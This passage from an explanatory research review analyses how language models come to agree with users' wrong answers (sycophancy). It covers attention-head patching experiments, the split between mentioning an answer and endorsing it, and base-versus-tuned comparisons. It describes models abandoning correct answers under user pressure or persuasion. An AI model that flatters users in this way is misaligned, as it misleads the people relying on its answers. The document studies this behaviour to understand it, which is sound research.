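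The two groups also carry different information. The researchers trained simple classifiers to identify an answer from a single head's output. With opinion heads, the classifiers could identify the stated wrong answer in the deceptive run but were poor at identifying the correct answer in either run. With answer retrieval heads, they could identify the answer the model was about to give, which was the correct one in the plain run and the stated one in the deceptive run.

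Patching Llama's four strongest opinion heads with activations from the plain run reduced agreement from 100% to 13.5%, and patching more heads changed little. In the other two models, the opinion is spread over more heads. The last two columns give the largest effects of zeroing a single opinion head.

| Model | Agreement after patching | Right answers regained under a wrong opinion | Right answers lost on plain prompts |
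|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% (4 heads) | up to 44 points | at most 6 points |
| Mistral-7B | 18.6% (10 heads) | up to 16.0 points | at most 4.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23.0% (10 heads) | up to 17.8 points | at most 5.3 points |

A single head out of 1,024 can restore up to 44% of the answers, but these percentages count changed answers, not the share of the shift that passes through a head. For example, if an opinion adds 3 to the logit of B and leaves B only 0.5 ahead of D, removing slightly more than a sixth of the increase brings D back. The normalised logit difference is a better guide to the share. It averaged 0.116 for Llama's ten strongest early heads in a version of the experiment with slightly different wording.

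### An opinion that shares no words with the answer

In most of these prompts, the opinion contains the letter that the model then produces, so the opinion heads could still be part of a copying circuit. To test this, Chen and colleagues had a language model write a description of every wrong option. The user now believes that the answer is "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars", without naming (B) or hydrogen. A program checked that each description contained neither the option's letter nor any of its content words.

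Across the early heads, effects in the description prompts correlated with effects in the original prompts at r = 0.86, and eight of the ten strongest heads were the same in both. This kind of opinion does not help an induction head find the answer. The description contains no bracket, so matching the final bracket leads only to the letters in the list of options, and matching "the answer is" leads to "the".

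The behaviour itself is at least as informative. In all three models, descriptions changed the answer on a larger share of questions than letters did. If the tuned models agreed mainly by copying the letter, taking the letter away should have lowered the rate. (A description also gives the model extra material, such as a true fact about hydrogen, so the higher rate does not show that the letter has no effect.)

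Two other variations provide less evidence about copying, because the opinion still contains the words of the answer. The opinion heads largely stayed the same on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions without answer letters (r = 0.85), and when the user objected in a second turn and proposed another answer (r = 0.73). Eight of the top ten heads were shared in each case. These results show that the heads don't depend on answer letters or on one conversational format.

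The description test rules out copying tokens but not copying meaning. One of the concept-level induction heads that Feucht and colleagues identified might attend to "the lightest and most abundant element" and carry forward something close to "hydrogen", regardless of the claim in the surrounding sentence. Chen and colleagues did not calculate concept-copying scores for the opinion heads, so the overlap between the two groups of heads is unknown.

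### Induction scores of the opinion heads

Chen and colleagues also scored every head on repeated random tokens. They counted a head as an induction head if it was in the top 5% for both prefix matching and copying. Seven heads in Llama qualified, none of them among the ten opinion heads. None of the twenty opinion heads in Mistral or the twenty in Gemma qualified either.

If the opinion heads were ordinary induction heads, many of them should have passed, so the result is evidence against that idea, but weaker evidence than it looks. Five of Mistral's twenty opinion heads and three of Gemma's were in the top 5% for prefix matching, compared with one expected by chance. Some of them apparently do attend the way an induction head does, and they failed only on the copying score.

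Opinion heads were almost bound to fail on the copying score because it counts only direct effects on the logits. Chen and colleagues look for opinion heads in the layers before any answer is readable at the output, so their search would tend to exclude heads that directly raise the right logit.

The copying criterion also excludes most prefix matchers. The top 5% of Llama's heads is about 51 heads, so roughly 44 of the strongest prefix matchers did not count as induction heads. Some of those probably match prefixes only weakly. Others may copy through later layers, which the copying score does not measure.

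### Moving a head's output to another question

A further experiment by Chen and colleagues partly addresses this weakness. They tested whether an opinion head carries the answer itself or only a reference that a later head uses to look it up. They paired unrelated TriviaQA questions, each with its own wrong opinion. They then patched one head's output from the first question's run into the second's and measured how much more likely the first question's wrong answer became.

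If a head carries the answer "Hydrogen", its output should still favour "Hydrogen" when inserted into a prompt about something else. Answer retrieval heads did this. Opinion heads had only about a fifth of the effect, and Chen and colleagues conclude that they mainly carry a reference. A head that copied the stated answer and relied on later layers to convert it into a logit should have had a larger effect.

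Copying content and copying a reference could still produce the same result. An opinion head might carry the content of the answer, which later heads would use as a search term to attend to a position containing "Hydrogen". The unrelated prompt has no such position, so the search term would have little effect there even though it is content.

The other possibility is a pointer, as in the position-based induction circuit that Olsson and colleagues saw signs of in GPT-2. The first head in that circuit passes on a position, which is a reference in Chen and colleagues' sense. The head would score low on prefix matching, because it attends to the earlier occurrence of a token rather than the token after it, and low on copying, because it raises no logit. Its output would also be useless in a prompt with different positions, yet the head would be half of a circuit that copies tokens mechanically.

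However, a pointer to the text after "the answer is (" can't explain agreement with a description, because no letter follows those words in the description prompt. The opinion heads in the tuned models must therefore do more than this, even if some of them also act as pointers when the user states a letter.

### What the later heads copy

Copying seems to happen at the retrieval step. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) studied four models from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo and Qwen families. They placed a persuasive passage for a wrong answer before the options of a factual question, then patched single heads from a run where a neutral sentence replaced the passage. One or two heads in each model accounted for most of the effect. The strongest head in Llama-3-8B is in layer 17, where answer retrieval begins in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B.

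These "decision heads" write whichever option they attend to. When Sun and colleagues patched only the Llama head's attention pattern in the persuaded run, the probability of the right answer rose by 42 percentage points, compared with 47 when they patched the head's whole output. The passage therefore acts mostly by changing where the head attends.

This differs from plain copying, even though the last step is a copy. The same head copies the right answer when no one has tried to persuade the model, and the passage's content determines which option it copies. A copying head in the path from statement to answer is therefore poor evidence that a model is merely repeating tokens. Showing that requires evidence about what directs the head's attention.

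In Sun and colleagues' account, earlier heads read key words in the passage and mark the favoured option at its own position in the list. Chen and colleagues' opinion heads write to the last position instead. The order of the text may explain the difference, because a passage placed before the options can influence the vectors at the options' positions, but an opinion placed after them cannot.

Sun and colleagues also removed the name of the wrong answer from the passages, for example by changing "Herodotus" to "the Father of History". Among questions that each model answered correctly without persuasion, Llama then chose the promoted answer on 30.7%, down from 42.5%, and Qwen on 21.0%, down from 53.0%. Across the four models, removing the name reduced the effect by 28% to 60%. The decision heads remained the strongest heads in every model.

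That is one of the few estimates of how much literal repetition contributes to a changed answer, but it is probably too high, because an indirect description is also harder to match to an option. It is also hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' finding that descriptions changed more answers than letters did. Chen and colleagues asked for descriptions that fit only one option, whereas Sun and colleagues replaced names inside existing passages, which may have made it less clear which answer the passage favoured.

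The decision heads also respond to good evidence. Sun and colleagues compared questions that a short text left unanswerable with versions in which extra context determined the answer. Patching the Llama head alone from the version with extra context into the ambiguous one produced the supported answer for 44.6% of the pairs. Removing such a head to stop a model from repeating a wrong answer would therefore also remove part of its ability to use evidence in its context.

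### When the user names no answer

A user can also express doubt without proposing another answer. Chen and colleagues had the user respond to the model's correct first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Llama then gave up its answer on 38.6% of the questions, Mistral on 10.7%, and Gemma on 0.8%, too few examples to analyse.

When the user expressed doubt without naming an answer, only four of Llama's ten strongest early heads were the same as when the user named one, and the correlation across early heads dropped to 0.27. Some heads reduced agreement when the user named an answer but increased it when the user only expressed doubt. Classifiers could identify the model's original correct answer from the output of several of these heads, and Chen and colleagues infer that the heads suppress that answer. This is plausible, but identifying an answer from a head's output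 does not by itself show that the head lowers that answer's logit.

The only answer given so far is the model's own correct one, so plain copying should make the model repeat it, which is the opposite of what happens here. Prefix-matching heads with negative copying scores could suppress the answer, but this is a guess, because Chen and colleagues do not report induction scores for the heads involved in doubt.

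Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied the same kind of doubt in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. They trained a classifier on each head's output to distinguish replies that abandoned a correct answer from those that kept it, then shifted the outputs of the most predictive heads away from the direction associated with giving in. The share of correct answers abandoned fell from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma and from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama. Random shifts in the same kind of component raised the share to 45.1% in Gemma but lowered it to 42.7% in Llama, so some of Llama's improvement may not depend on the direction.

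In Gemma, the predictive heads attended mostly to the user's objection and to the model's own apology. Genadi and colleagues take this as a sign that the heads make the model give too much weight to the objection. But they measured attention from the words of the apology and the second answer, when the model had often already begun to abandon its first answer. The pattern could therefore be partly a result of the change of answer rather than its cause.

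### Heads that respond to a false statement

Silencing some heads makes a model agree more. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) looked for heads whose output depends on whether the user is right. In each pair of prompts, the user states an answer and asks "Am I correct?", but the answer is wrong in one prompt and correct in the other. Because both prompts contain an opinion, comparing them largely cancels out anything that carries an opinion or copies an answer, and leaves the heads that respond to truth or falsehood.

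Many of the same heads ranked highly when the model only had to judge whether an isolated statement was true. In the tuned Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same for both tasks. Setting those 13 to zero raised agreement with wrong answers from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on isolated statements barely changed (69% to 70%). Pandey concludes that the model detects the error but agrees anyway, and that these heads limit the agreement. In Qwen3-8B, zeroing the corresponding heads had the opposite effect, lowering agreement by 61 points.

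Pandey also tested the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B and found that 7 of the top 15 heads were the same for the two tasks, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. A base model may thus already have heads that respond when a stated answer is false, which it would need to discount that answer. Qwen is not an ideal example, though, because instruction-tuned models helped prepare its pretraining data.

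### The same heads in the base version of Llama

Chen and colleagues repeated the patching on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to find out whether later training creates the opinion heads. They changed the wording because a base model has not learned from chat training who "I" refers to in "I believe". The plain prompt gives the question and the four choices and ends with "The answer is (". The deceptive prompt adds "The answer is (B)." just before that ending, so it is the planet prompt with a different question. They ran the tuned model on the same wording inside its chat template.

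| | Early heads | Late heads |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt used to measure the effect | Deceptive | Label-swapped |
| Shared among the ten strongest | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation between base and tuned | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Slope of tuned effects on base effects | 1.33 | 1.01 |
| Average effect of the tuned model's top ten, in the tuned model | 0.116 | 0.118 |
| Average effect of the same heads in the base model | 0.051 | 0.117 |

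Two random sets of ten from the 544 early heads would usually have none in common, so seven shared heads is far more than chance would produce. At least part of this group clearly existed before later training, which more than doubled the average effect of the strongest early heads and left the answer retrieval heads almost unchanged.

Part of that doubling could be an artefact of selection, because the ten heads were chosen as the strongest in the tuned model, and heads chosen this way tend to have weaker effects in another model. But the standard deviation of effects across all the early heads is also about twice as large in the tuned model. Dividing the regression slope by the correlation gives the ratio of the two standard deviations, which is 1.33 / 0.68, or about 2, for the early heads and about 1.05 for the late heads. The early heads as a group therefore matter roughly twice as much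 in the tuned model, and selection alone can't explain the increase.

Patching one of these ten heads undoes about 12% of the tuned model's shift and about 5% of the base model's. The smaller share means that more of the base model's shift takes some other route or is spread more thinly over many heads. Induction heads and entrainment heads are obvious candidates for the other route. The smaller share does not mean that the stated answer moves the base model less, and Yao and colleagues found that it moves base models by several logits.

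The comparison could easily have missed late heads that copy a stated answer, because it measures late heads only on the label-swapped prompts, which contain no stated answer. For example, an induction head in layer 20 of the base model might attend to the "B" in "The answer is (B)" and raise the logit for "B". The first column would leave it out because it covers only early heads, and the second would not show how it responds to a stated answer. Ranking the base model's late heads on the deceptive prompts would reveal it.

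The early heads carry "The answer is (B)." even though the sentence doesn't present the answer as anyone's opinion. Chen and colleagues do not report how many of the tuned model's ten strongest heads on this prompt were also among its ten strongest when a user stated a belief. If most were the same, "opinion head" is too narrow a name for a head that carries any stated answer, including one that the model is using as evidence or expects the document to repeat.

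### How much of this applies to base models

As in the planet prompt, the repeated phrase "The answer is (" triggers induction heads in the base model. The tuned model's main prompts have the same weakness, since they repeat "I believe the answer is (". The description test resolves this problem for the tuned model, but it remains unresolved for the base model. Running the tuned model on the same wording makes the two versions comparable, but the trigger is still present for both.

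Chen and colleagues report induction scores only for the tuned models. The base model's scores are probably similar, because induction heads form early in pretraining and later training barely altered the answer retrieval heads. Still, the early heads are the ones that changed, and three of the base model's ten strongest heads are not among the tuned model's ten strongest. Those three are the most likely to be copying heads that later training made less important, and their induction scores would be quick to compute.

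Moving head outputs between questions partly addresses the objection that the copying score ignores indirect effects, but only for the tuned models and only for heads that carry the answer's content. A head's role could have changed during later training. In the base model it might help copy the token after a matching phrase, and other heads might have learned only later to use its output for opinions in general. The head would then have similar effects in both models on a prompt that repeats a letter, although only the tuned model would use it to carry a view.

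Existing methods could separate these possibilities, using a base prompt that contains "The answer is the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars." and ends with "The answer is (" as before. If the base model still moved towards hydrogen and the same early heads carried the shift, token copying would not be enough to explain its agreement. If the shift disappeared, that would favour copying, provided the base model could match the description to the right option when asked.

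Even that result would not separate the effect of endorsing an answer from the effect of singling it out, because all of Chen and colleagues' prompts that single out a wrong answer also endorse it. A head that carried whichever option the text had just singled out, even one the writer went on to reject, would pass the description test and every other test they ran.

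## Prompts that separate mention from endorsement

A user who writes "I think the answer is (B)" puts the letter B into the prompt and also endorses that answer. Most experiments compare this prompt with one that lacks the sentence, so they measure the combined effect of mention and endorsement. *Not One Belief* (2026) points out that earlier work on sycophancy usually does not separate the user's stance from the words of the stated answer. Separating them requires a third prompt, in which (B) is mentioned but nobody endorses it.

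### Two effects in one shift

Let $L$ be the logit of the stated wrong answer minus the logit of the right one. The experimenter measures it with no mention ($L_0$), with a neutral mention ($L_M$) and with an opinion ($L_O$). The total effect then splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{L_O - L_0}_{\text{total effect}} = \underbrace{(L_M - L_0)}_{\text{mention effect}} + \underbrace{(L_O - L_M)}_{\text{endorsement effect}}$$

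Suppose that on the planet question $L$ is −2.0 with no mention, −0.8 after "One of the options is (B)", and +0.4 after "I think the answer is (B)" (these numbers are invented). The mention effect and the endorsement effect are then both 1.2. If the mention effect is all plain copying and the endorsement effect includes none, copying accounts for half of the logit shift. But copying alone would not change the model's answer, because (D) is still 0.8 ahead after the neutral mention.

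That zero depends on which effect comes first in the calculation. Endorsement alone would also have left (B) 0.8 behind, so taking the copying out of the opinion prompt would restore the right answer. Copying is thus responsible for none of the change if it is added first and for all of it if it is removed last. The result also depends on how far ahead the right answer was:

| Lead of (D) with no mention | After the neutral mention | After the opinion |
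|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | (B) leads by 0.2 | (B) leads by 1.4 |
| 2.0 | (D) leads by 0.8 | (B) leads by 0.4 |
| 3.0 | (D) leads by 1.8 | (D) leads by 0.6 |

The two effects are the same size in every row, but the mention alone changes the answer in the first row, and nothing changes it in the last. Only the logits give a consistent measure of how much of the shift is copying.

Without a prompt that mentions the wrong answer neutrally, researchers can easily credit endorsement with the whole effect, including any part due to mention alone. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 56 open models with eight statements that endorsed a wrong answer and five controls that endorsed nothing, such as a user saying that they were a professor. The statements changed between 17% and 55% of answers, while every control changed fewer than 1%.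 De Marez and colleagues attribute the difference to endorsement, but the controls never name the wrong answer, so the comparison measures the combined effect of mentioning and endorsing it.

Comparing their statements with one another is more useful, because every version named the same answer. As the user's stated certainty went from "very unsure" to "very sure", the share of changed answers rose from 17% to 24%, 34% and 47%, an increase that mention alone can't explain. These rates combine base and tuned models, but the statements fell into the same tiers of effectiveness in 52 of the 56 models. The pattern can't be confined to tuned models, because all six model families included base models and only four models were exceptions.

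### What each explanation predicts

The next table gives the predicted change when we add a sentence to the planet prompt, where (B) is Mars and (D) is the right answer. "Evidence" here means evidence about the planets, which sometimes leads to a different prediction than evidence about how the document will continue.

| Added text | Plain copying | Use as evidence | Deference to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
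| "The answer is (B)", with no speaker | B rises | B rises | No change |
| A biography of a user who would choose B | No change | B rises if the user seems informed | B rises |
| A user's description of Mars that shares no words with the option | No change | B rises | B rises |
| A user's statement that the answer is not (B) | B rises | B falls | B falls |
| A letter drawn at random, which happens to be B | B rises | No change | No change |
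| A third party's opinion that the answer is (B) | Same rise as for the user | Same rise as for an equally reliable user | Smaller rise than for the user |
| "Are you sure?" after the model has answered D | D stays or rises | D falls a little | D falls |

Most tests repeat the answer's letter in the prompt, which is the least informative case because copying and evidence would both make that letter more likely. The biography and the description rule out copying of the letter, as the descriptions did when Chen and colleagues tested tuned models. But neither prompt separates evidence from deference or shows how much copying adds when the letter appears in the prompt.

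### Rejecting an answer

Copying and the other two explanations predict opposite changes only when the prompt rejects an answer. If "The answer is not (B)" makes B more likely, the model is probably copying. If it makes B less likely, the model may still be copying, but with other effects outweighing it.

Averaging the effects of asserting and rejecting (B) usually doesn't isolate the mention effect. The endorsement effects don't cancel, because ruling out one option in four is weaker evidence than choosing one. In the earlier example, a writer who states the right answer 70% of the time shifts the log-odds of B against D by about +1.9. Suppose another writer rules out one option, and 90% of the time it is a wrong one, chosen evenly from the three. This writer would reject B 10% of the time if B were right and 30% of the time if D were right, so the rejection shifts the log-odds by log(1/3),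 or about −1.1. With a mention effect of 1.2, the model would move by +3.1 after the assertion and +0.1 after the rejection. The average, 1.6, overstates the mention effect by a third. The rejected answer also ends up slightly more likely than before, although the model has correctly used the rejection as evidence.

Negated mentions date back to at least 2023, when Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five tuned AI assistants in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. One prompt added "I don't think the answer is [correct answer]" to a question. Copying the named answer should raise accuracy, while deferring to the user or treating the user's statement as evidence should lower it. Copying therefore can't explain a drop in accuracy, though it could make the drop smaller by an unknown amount. The experiment did not test base models.

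Yao and colleagues tested six negated sentences on base models, such as "I think the answer is not B" and "A professor in this field told me the answer isn't B". They report how often the letter the model wrote matched the one with the highest logit, but not which way the sentences moved the logits. Reporting that direction would need no new experiment, and it would be one of the most useful results for testing the copying hypothesis.

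### A neutral mention on base models

Yao and colleagues also ran a matched control on the base versions of OLMo-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. They replaced the opinion before the question with "One of the listed options is B" or "The letter B appears among the choices". For each question, they picked one wrong answer at random and used its letter in every opinion and control sentence.

In every model and on every dataset, the control produced at least half the shift that "A professor who specializes in this topic said the answer is B" did, and in some cases all of it. It produced between a third and three quarters of the shift from the strongest sentence, "I insist the answer is B". In the base models, stating the answer as the user's plain opinion or the professor's added only about one logit to the effect of mentioning it. The user's opinion moves Llama by 2 to 4 logits in total,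 so mentioning the answer would account for roughly 1 to 3 of them.

This is the most direct evidence that much of a base model's shift toward a stated answer doesn't require endorsement. It doesn't quite measure plain copying, because the control can lead to an overestimate or an underestimate.

The mention effect may include more than copying. "One of the listed options is B" would be just as true of any other listed letter, but people seldom single out an option for no reason. In ordinary text such a sentence might be a hint, so a good predictor of text would give B a higher probability after it.

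The endorsement effect may include some copying. The opinion puts "the answer is" before the letter and the control does not, so a loose prefix match with the final "Answer:" could make B more likely after the opinion than after the control. The calculation would count that difference as endorsement. A better control would keep the phrase without asserting that the answer is B, as in "Tick the first box if the answer is B." No published test of base models appears to have used such a control.

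Another design avoids the neutral sentence. An experimenter could compare "I think the answer is B rather than D" with "I think the answer is D rather than B". Both sentences mention both letters, so a head that copied each letter equally would not favor either letter. The order of the letters would still matter, so the experimenter would need to add versions that reverse it ("not D but B") and average the results.

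### Random and unreliable sources

Yao and colleagues' set also includes "I picked one of the options at random, and it came out B." Like the other main sentences they compare, this one did not move the models away from the letter it named. A random pick contains no evidence about the question, so a rise in B's probability would fit plain copying. It could also come from predicting how the document continues, since someone who has just picked B at random may be about to write it down as a guess.

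Another prompt provides a stricter test by attributing answer B to a stranger "who gets these things wrong almost every time". If that means 95% of the time, with the errors spread evenly over the other three options, the stranger would say B 5% of the time when B is right and about 32% of the time when D is right. A model that used this as evidence should lower the log-odds of B against D by about 1.8, apart from any copying.

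The stranger's claim moved the base models about as far as the neutral mention did. The two effects differed by at most 0.6 logits, even in models with 70 billion parameters or more. But the tuned versions of Qwen with at least 14 billion parameters discounted the stranger's claim by 3.6 to 4.3 logits in chat format.

Yao and colleagues conclude that base models treat a claim as evidence and weigh it by its source. The professor's extra logit supports this, because the professor and the stranger name the same letter. But the models seem to adjust for the source in only one direction. They give extra weight to a credible source, but they give a discredited source about as much weight as a bare mention. A model would do the same if it copied the letter and then added a modest bonus for words like "professor".

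### First-person and third-party opinions

Researchers can test for deference by attributing the same letter to the user and then to an equally well-informed third party. Of the three explanations, only deference predicts a larger shift when the letter is attributed to the user.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, ran this comparison on seven models, most with about 7 billion parameters, using four-choice questions from MMLU. The user's stated opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B", always named a wrong letter, and the models chose that letter on 63.7% of questions on average. When the user also claimed to be a beginner, an intermediate or an expert, the claimed level made a difference of at most 4.4% in any model. The researchers then rewrote the descriptions and opinions in the third person, replacing "I believe" with "they believe". All seven models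 chose the stated letter more often in the first-person version, by 13.6% on average.

The letter and the expertise were the same in both versions, so neither copying nor the source's reliability explains the difference. The difference also isn't limited to tuned models. One of the seven models was Pythia-6.9B, a base model, and OPT-6.7B and Falcon-7B are also listed without the "Instruct" label that the other four have.

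A base model, though, could favour the first-person opinion without deference, because it predicts that a writer will be consistent. In plain text, the person who writes "I believe the right answer is B" may also write the answer that follows, and people usually repeat their own answers. A sentence about what "they" believe creates a weaker expectation that the answer will be B.

Yao and colleagues have some evidence for this. In plain format, the user's opinion moved the 8-billion-parameter Llama base model 0.75 logits further than the professor's. When they labelled the speakers "User:" and "Assistant:" for the OLMo-2 base model, the order reversed and the professor's opinion had the larger effect. The labels show that the user and the writer of the answer are different people, which should weaken an effect that depends on consistency but preserve or even strengthen one that depends on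 deference. They ran this format on only one base model, so the result is suggestive at best.

The user's advantage also shrinks as models get larger. It was only 0.13 logits in the 70-billion-parameter Llama base model, and across the Qwen base models it went from +0.5 to −0.5. If base models mainly deferred to users, we would not expect them to lose that preference as they grew. They might well come to prefer the professor, though, if they were getting better at judging sources.

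Li and colleagues' percentages measure how often a model chooses the stated letter across all questions, including those it would have answered wrongly anyway. On those questions the model has no correct answer to give up, and a small difference in logits can change many choices. The percentages therefore do not measure how large the first-person effect is in logits.

Stating a wish in the prompt might separate deference from evidence better than changing the grammatical person does. Yao and colleagues' set includes "For reasons of my own, I'm really hoping the answer is B", which is no evidence that B is right but gives an agreeable character a reason to choose it.

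### Doubt that names no answer

Base models mostly keep their answers when the user only expresses doubt, as in "Are you sure?" This is consistent with copying, but also with a model that responds to evidence, since an objection without a reason or an alternative is weak grounds for changing a correct answer.

Replying "I think the answer is B" instead of "Are you sure?" adds a mention of B, an objection and an endorsement of B, so comparing the two replies does not show which addition matters. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) examines a related problem in SycEval, a sycophancy benchmark. SycEval's challenges name a wrong option when they come before the model's answer but not when they come after it, so the two kinds differ both in timing and in whether they name an option. The paper adds a challenge that comes after the answer and names the wrong option.

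That addition makes the timing comparable but still combines mention with endorsement. A second-turn control could use the prompt "One of the options was B. Please give your final answer." Yao and colleagues used the second sentence alone, so adding the first would be the only change needed to measure the effect of mention in conversation.

### Copying and cue-following after tuning

If copying explained why models follow suggested answers, the two should change together during later training, but at first sight they do not. Niu and colleagues, as well as Liu and Chu, found nearly the same entrainment in the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, while Gupta and colleagues found that the tuned version was far more likely to follow a cue. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports a smaller increase for prompts in which several authorities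 make a wrong claim.

| Measurement on Llama-3.1-8B | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the logit of a random word (Niu and colleagues) | 4.01 | 4.33 |
| Rise in log-probability per token of a repeated sentence (Liu and Chu) | 2.11 | 2.14 |
| Flips as a share of flips and resistances, seven cues (Gupta and colleagues) | 0.3% | 46.9% |
| Wrong claims followed, several authorities (*Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*) | 72% to 81% | 90% to 91% |

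The table is weak evidence that later training leaves copying alone and adds something else, such as deference, though this may be true. The last two rows differ by more than 70 points for the base model, although both count how often it adopts a wrong answer from the prompt. Much of the contrast in the third row therefore probably comes from how answers were requested in the prompts.

Yao and colleagues' logits also make Llama a poor example. Later training left the effects of the professor's and the user's endorsements about where they were in the base model, roughly one logit above a mention. In OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, it raised them to between two and four logits above a mention. However, Llama is the model with entrainment measurements for both the base and later-trained versions from two separate studies.

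Even in the other families, the growth may partly reflect a change of scale. De Marez and colleagues note that the same pressure shifts a more confident model further in absolute logits, so they also divide each shift by the spread of the model's own leads. Copying could have grown in the same way. A bare mention produced at least half of the professor's effect in every model, so if the professor adds two logits to a mention in a tuned model, the mention alone must add at least two.

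The two kinds of test also differ in their prompts and in what they measure. The entrainment tests mention an unlikely word for the first time, while the cue tests mention a plausible letter for the second time. Entrainment is a rise in a single logit, but a model follows a cue only if the stated answer overtakes the right one. Niu and colleagues found that irrelevant and random contexts slightly lowered the right answer's logit in every model except the tuned Llama, so the same rise in the mentioned word's logit narrowed the right answer's lead more in the base model.

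Tuning also does not always make models follow suggestions more often. De Marez and colleagues found that it mainly increased the right answer's lead, and that large tuned models were usually harder to sway than their base versions, while small ones could be easier. Comparing the mention and endorsement effects on the same questions, before and after tuning, would avoid most of these problems. Yao and colleagues have already run the necessary prompts on 13 models. The mention effect alone, scaled by each model's leads, would show whether tuning also changes copying.

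## What removing heads can and cannot measure

Comparing prompts shows how far a model moves when an answer is mentioned, but not which components move it. Removing heads looks like a more direct test. Take out the heads that copy, run the same prompts again, and count the agreement that disappears as copying. If $E$ is the effect of the stated answer on the log-odds in the intact model, and $E'$ is the same effect with the heads removed from both prompts, then

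$$\text{copied share} = \frac{E - E'}{E}$$

This is only the copied share if five premises hold:

1. The removed heads do nothing except copy.
2. They include every route by which the model copies.
3. The rest of the model does not compensate for their absence.
4. The effects of different components add up.
5. The removal does no general damage.

No published study appears to have made this argument in full for a stated answer in a base model. The closest experiment used incorrect worked examples rather than a stated answer.

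### The closest precedent in a base model

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, up to 40 labelled examples and then a new item to classify. The labels were either all correct or all wrong. The wrong labels followed a fixed rule, so every vegetable in a prompt might be labelled "sport". Across 14 datasets, average accuracy was 65.5% after correct examples and 37.4% after wrong ones.

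The logit lens showed similar accuracy for the two kinds of prompt in early layers and a sharp split around layers 13 and 14. Halawi and colleagues therefore looked for late heads that attend to the labels of similar examples. For a new item $x$ and earlier labels $y_i$, they scored each head by

$$\sum_{i:\ \text{same class as } x} a(x, y_i)\ -\ \frac{1}{\#\text{labels} - 1}\sum_{i:\ \text{other classes}} a(x, y_i)$$

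where $a$ is the attention weight. They chose the five highest-scoring heads, about 1% of the total, on a toy dataset of vegetables, sports and animals, and set their outputs to zero on the other 14 datasets. The gap between correct and wrong examples narrowed by 38.9% on average, and accuracy after correct examples fell by only 1.3 points. Removing five random heads barely helped. On the toy dataset, the five heads raised the logit of the wrong label by 6.5 more than that of the right one, compared with −0.04 for random sets.

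This is good evidence that a few heads in a base model pass on wrong labels, especially since the researchers chose the heads on one dataset and tested them on others. But 38.9% is how much the accuracy gap narrowed, not the share of wrong answers that came from copying. The narrowing also depends heavily on the prompt. When only half of the examples had wrong labels, the gap narrowed by 15.1% on average. It shrank by 89% on one sentiment dataset and by 66% on a set of poems, but grew by 20% on a set of sentence pairs. Removing random heads appeared to widen the gap by 16.5% in that condition, but nearly all of this came from one dataset where the gap more than tripled, presumably because it was tiny to begin with.

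### Heads with more than one function

The heads that Halawi and colleagues removed match words by category rather than by identical tokens. At "beet", they attend to the labels of "tomato" and "garlic", so something earlier in the network has already grouped these words as vegetables. In a text that has labelled every vegetable "sport", "sport" is the best guess for the next label. Removing the heads takes away the ability to follow a labelling rule, which is as much using evidence as copying. The decision heads that Sun and colleagues found raise the same problem, since they respond to good evidence as well as to persuasion.

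When the examples are correct, the label the heads copy is usually the one the model would have chosen anyway. The heads could therefore be copying labels in the same way after correct and false examples, even though removing them causes only a small loss after correct ones.

Few heads have a thoroughly documented function. One of the best examples is a head in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied in *Copy Suppression*. They concluded that its main role is to stop the model from copying. When earlier layers predict a token that is already in the context, the head attends to that token and lowers its logit. For instance, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, and the head lowers the logit for "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

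To test how complete this account is, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except suppress copies. If $D_{\text{partial}}$ is the average change in the model's predictions after this deletion and $D_{\text{full}}$ is the change after removing the head's direct effect altogether, the explained share is

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{partial}}}{D_{\text{full}}} = 76.9\%$$

So even for this head, in a very small model, the description doesn't account for almost a quarter of the effect. A claim that thirty or so heads in Llama "only copy" would need to pass the same test, which nobody has run on those heads.

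Researchers can defend the premise with a less demanding test. Plain copying is defined by behaviour, so they can check whether each head raises the logit of B equally after "The answer is (B)", after "The answer is not (B)" and after a random draw that produced B. They would remove from the list any head that distinguishes between these cases. The remaining heads might still have other functions elsewhere, but those functions would matter less for this measurement.

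### Routes left in place

The list of heads to remove can also be incomplete. If researchers remove only induction heads, entrainment heads and concept-level heads may still repeat the answer, and their copying would then look like deference or use of evidence.

Halawi and colleagues also zeroed every attention head after layer 16 in GPT-J. Average accuracy was then 47.6% after wrong examples and 64.5% after correct ones, so the gap shrank from 28 points to 17, or by about 40%. Removing five heads alone shrank the gap by a similar percentage, although the two percentages were averaged differently. Only heads move information between positions, so heads in layer 16 or earlier must have moved the information behind the remaining gap.

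*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) later traced a related task in more detail and identified two further groups of heads involved in handling false examples. The number of heads removed also matters. On the toy dataset, removing 15, 35 or 75 heads improved accuracy after wrong examples more than removing five did, so five was a convenient cut-off and not the number of heads in the mechanism.

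Attention patterns may not be enough to complete the list. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, had the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B play agreeable characters in 948 situations involving social pressure, and compared six measures of each head's attention and output with the effect of removing it. Head 7 in layer 30 stood out when they removed it, but not on any of the six measures. Head 12 in layer 26 had the largest shift in attention, but removing it barely changed the output. A prefix-matching score also measures attention, so using it to choose heads could leave out one that affects the output or include one that barely does.

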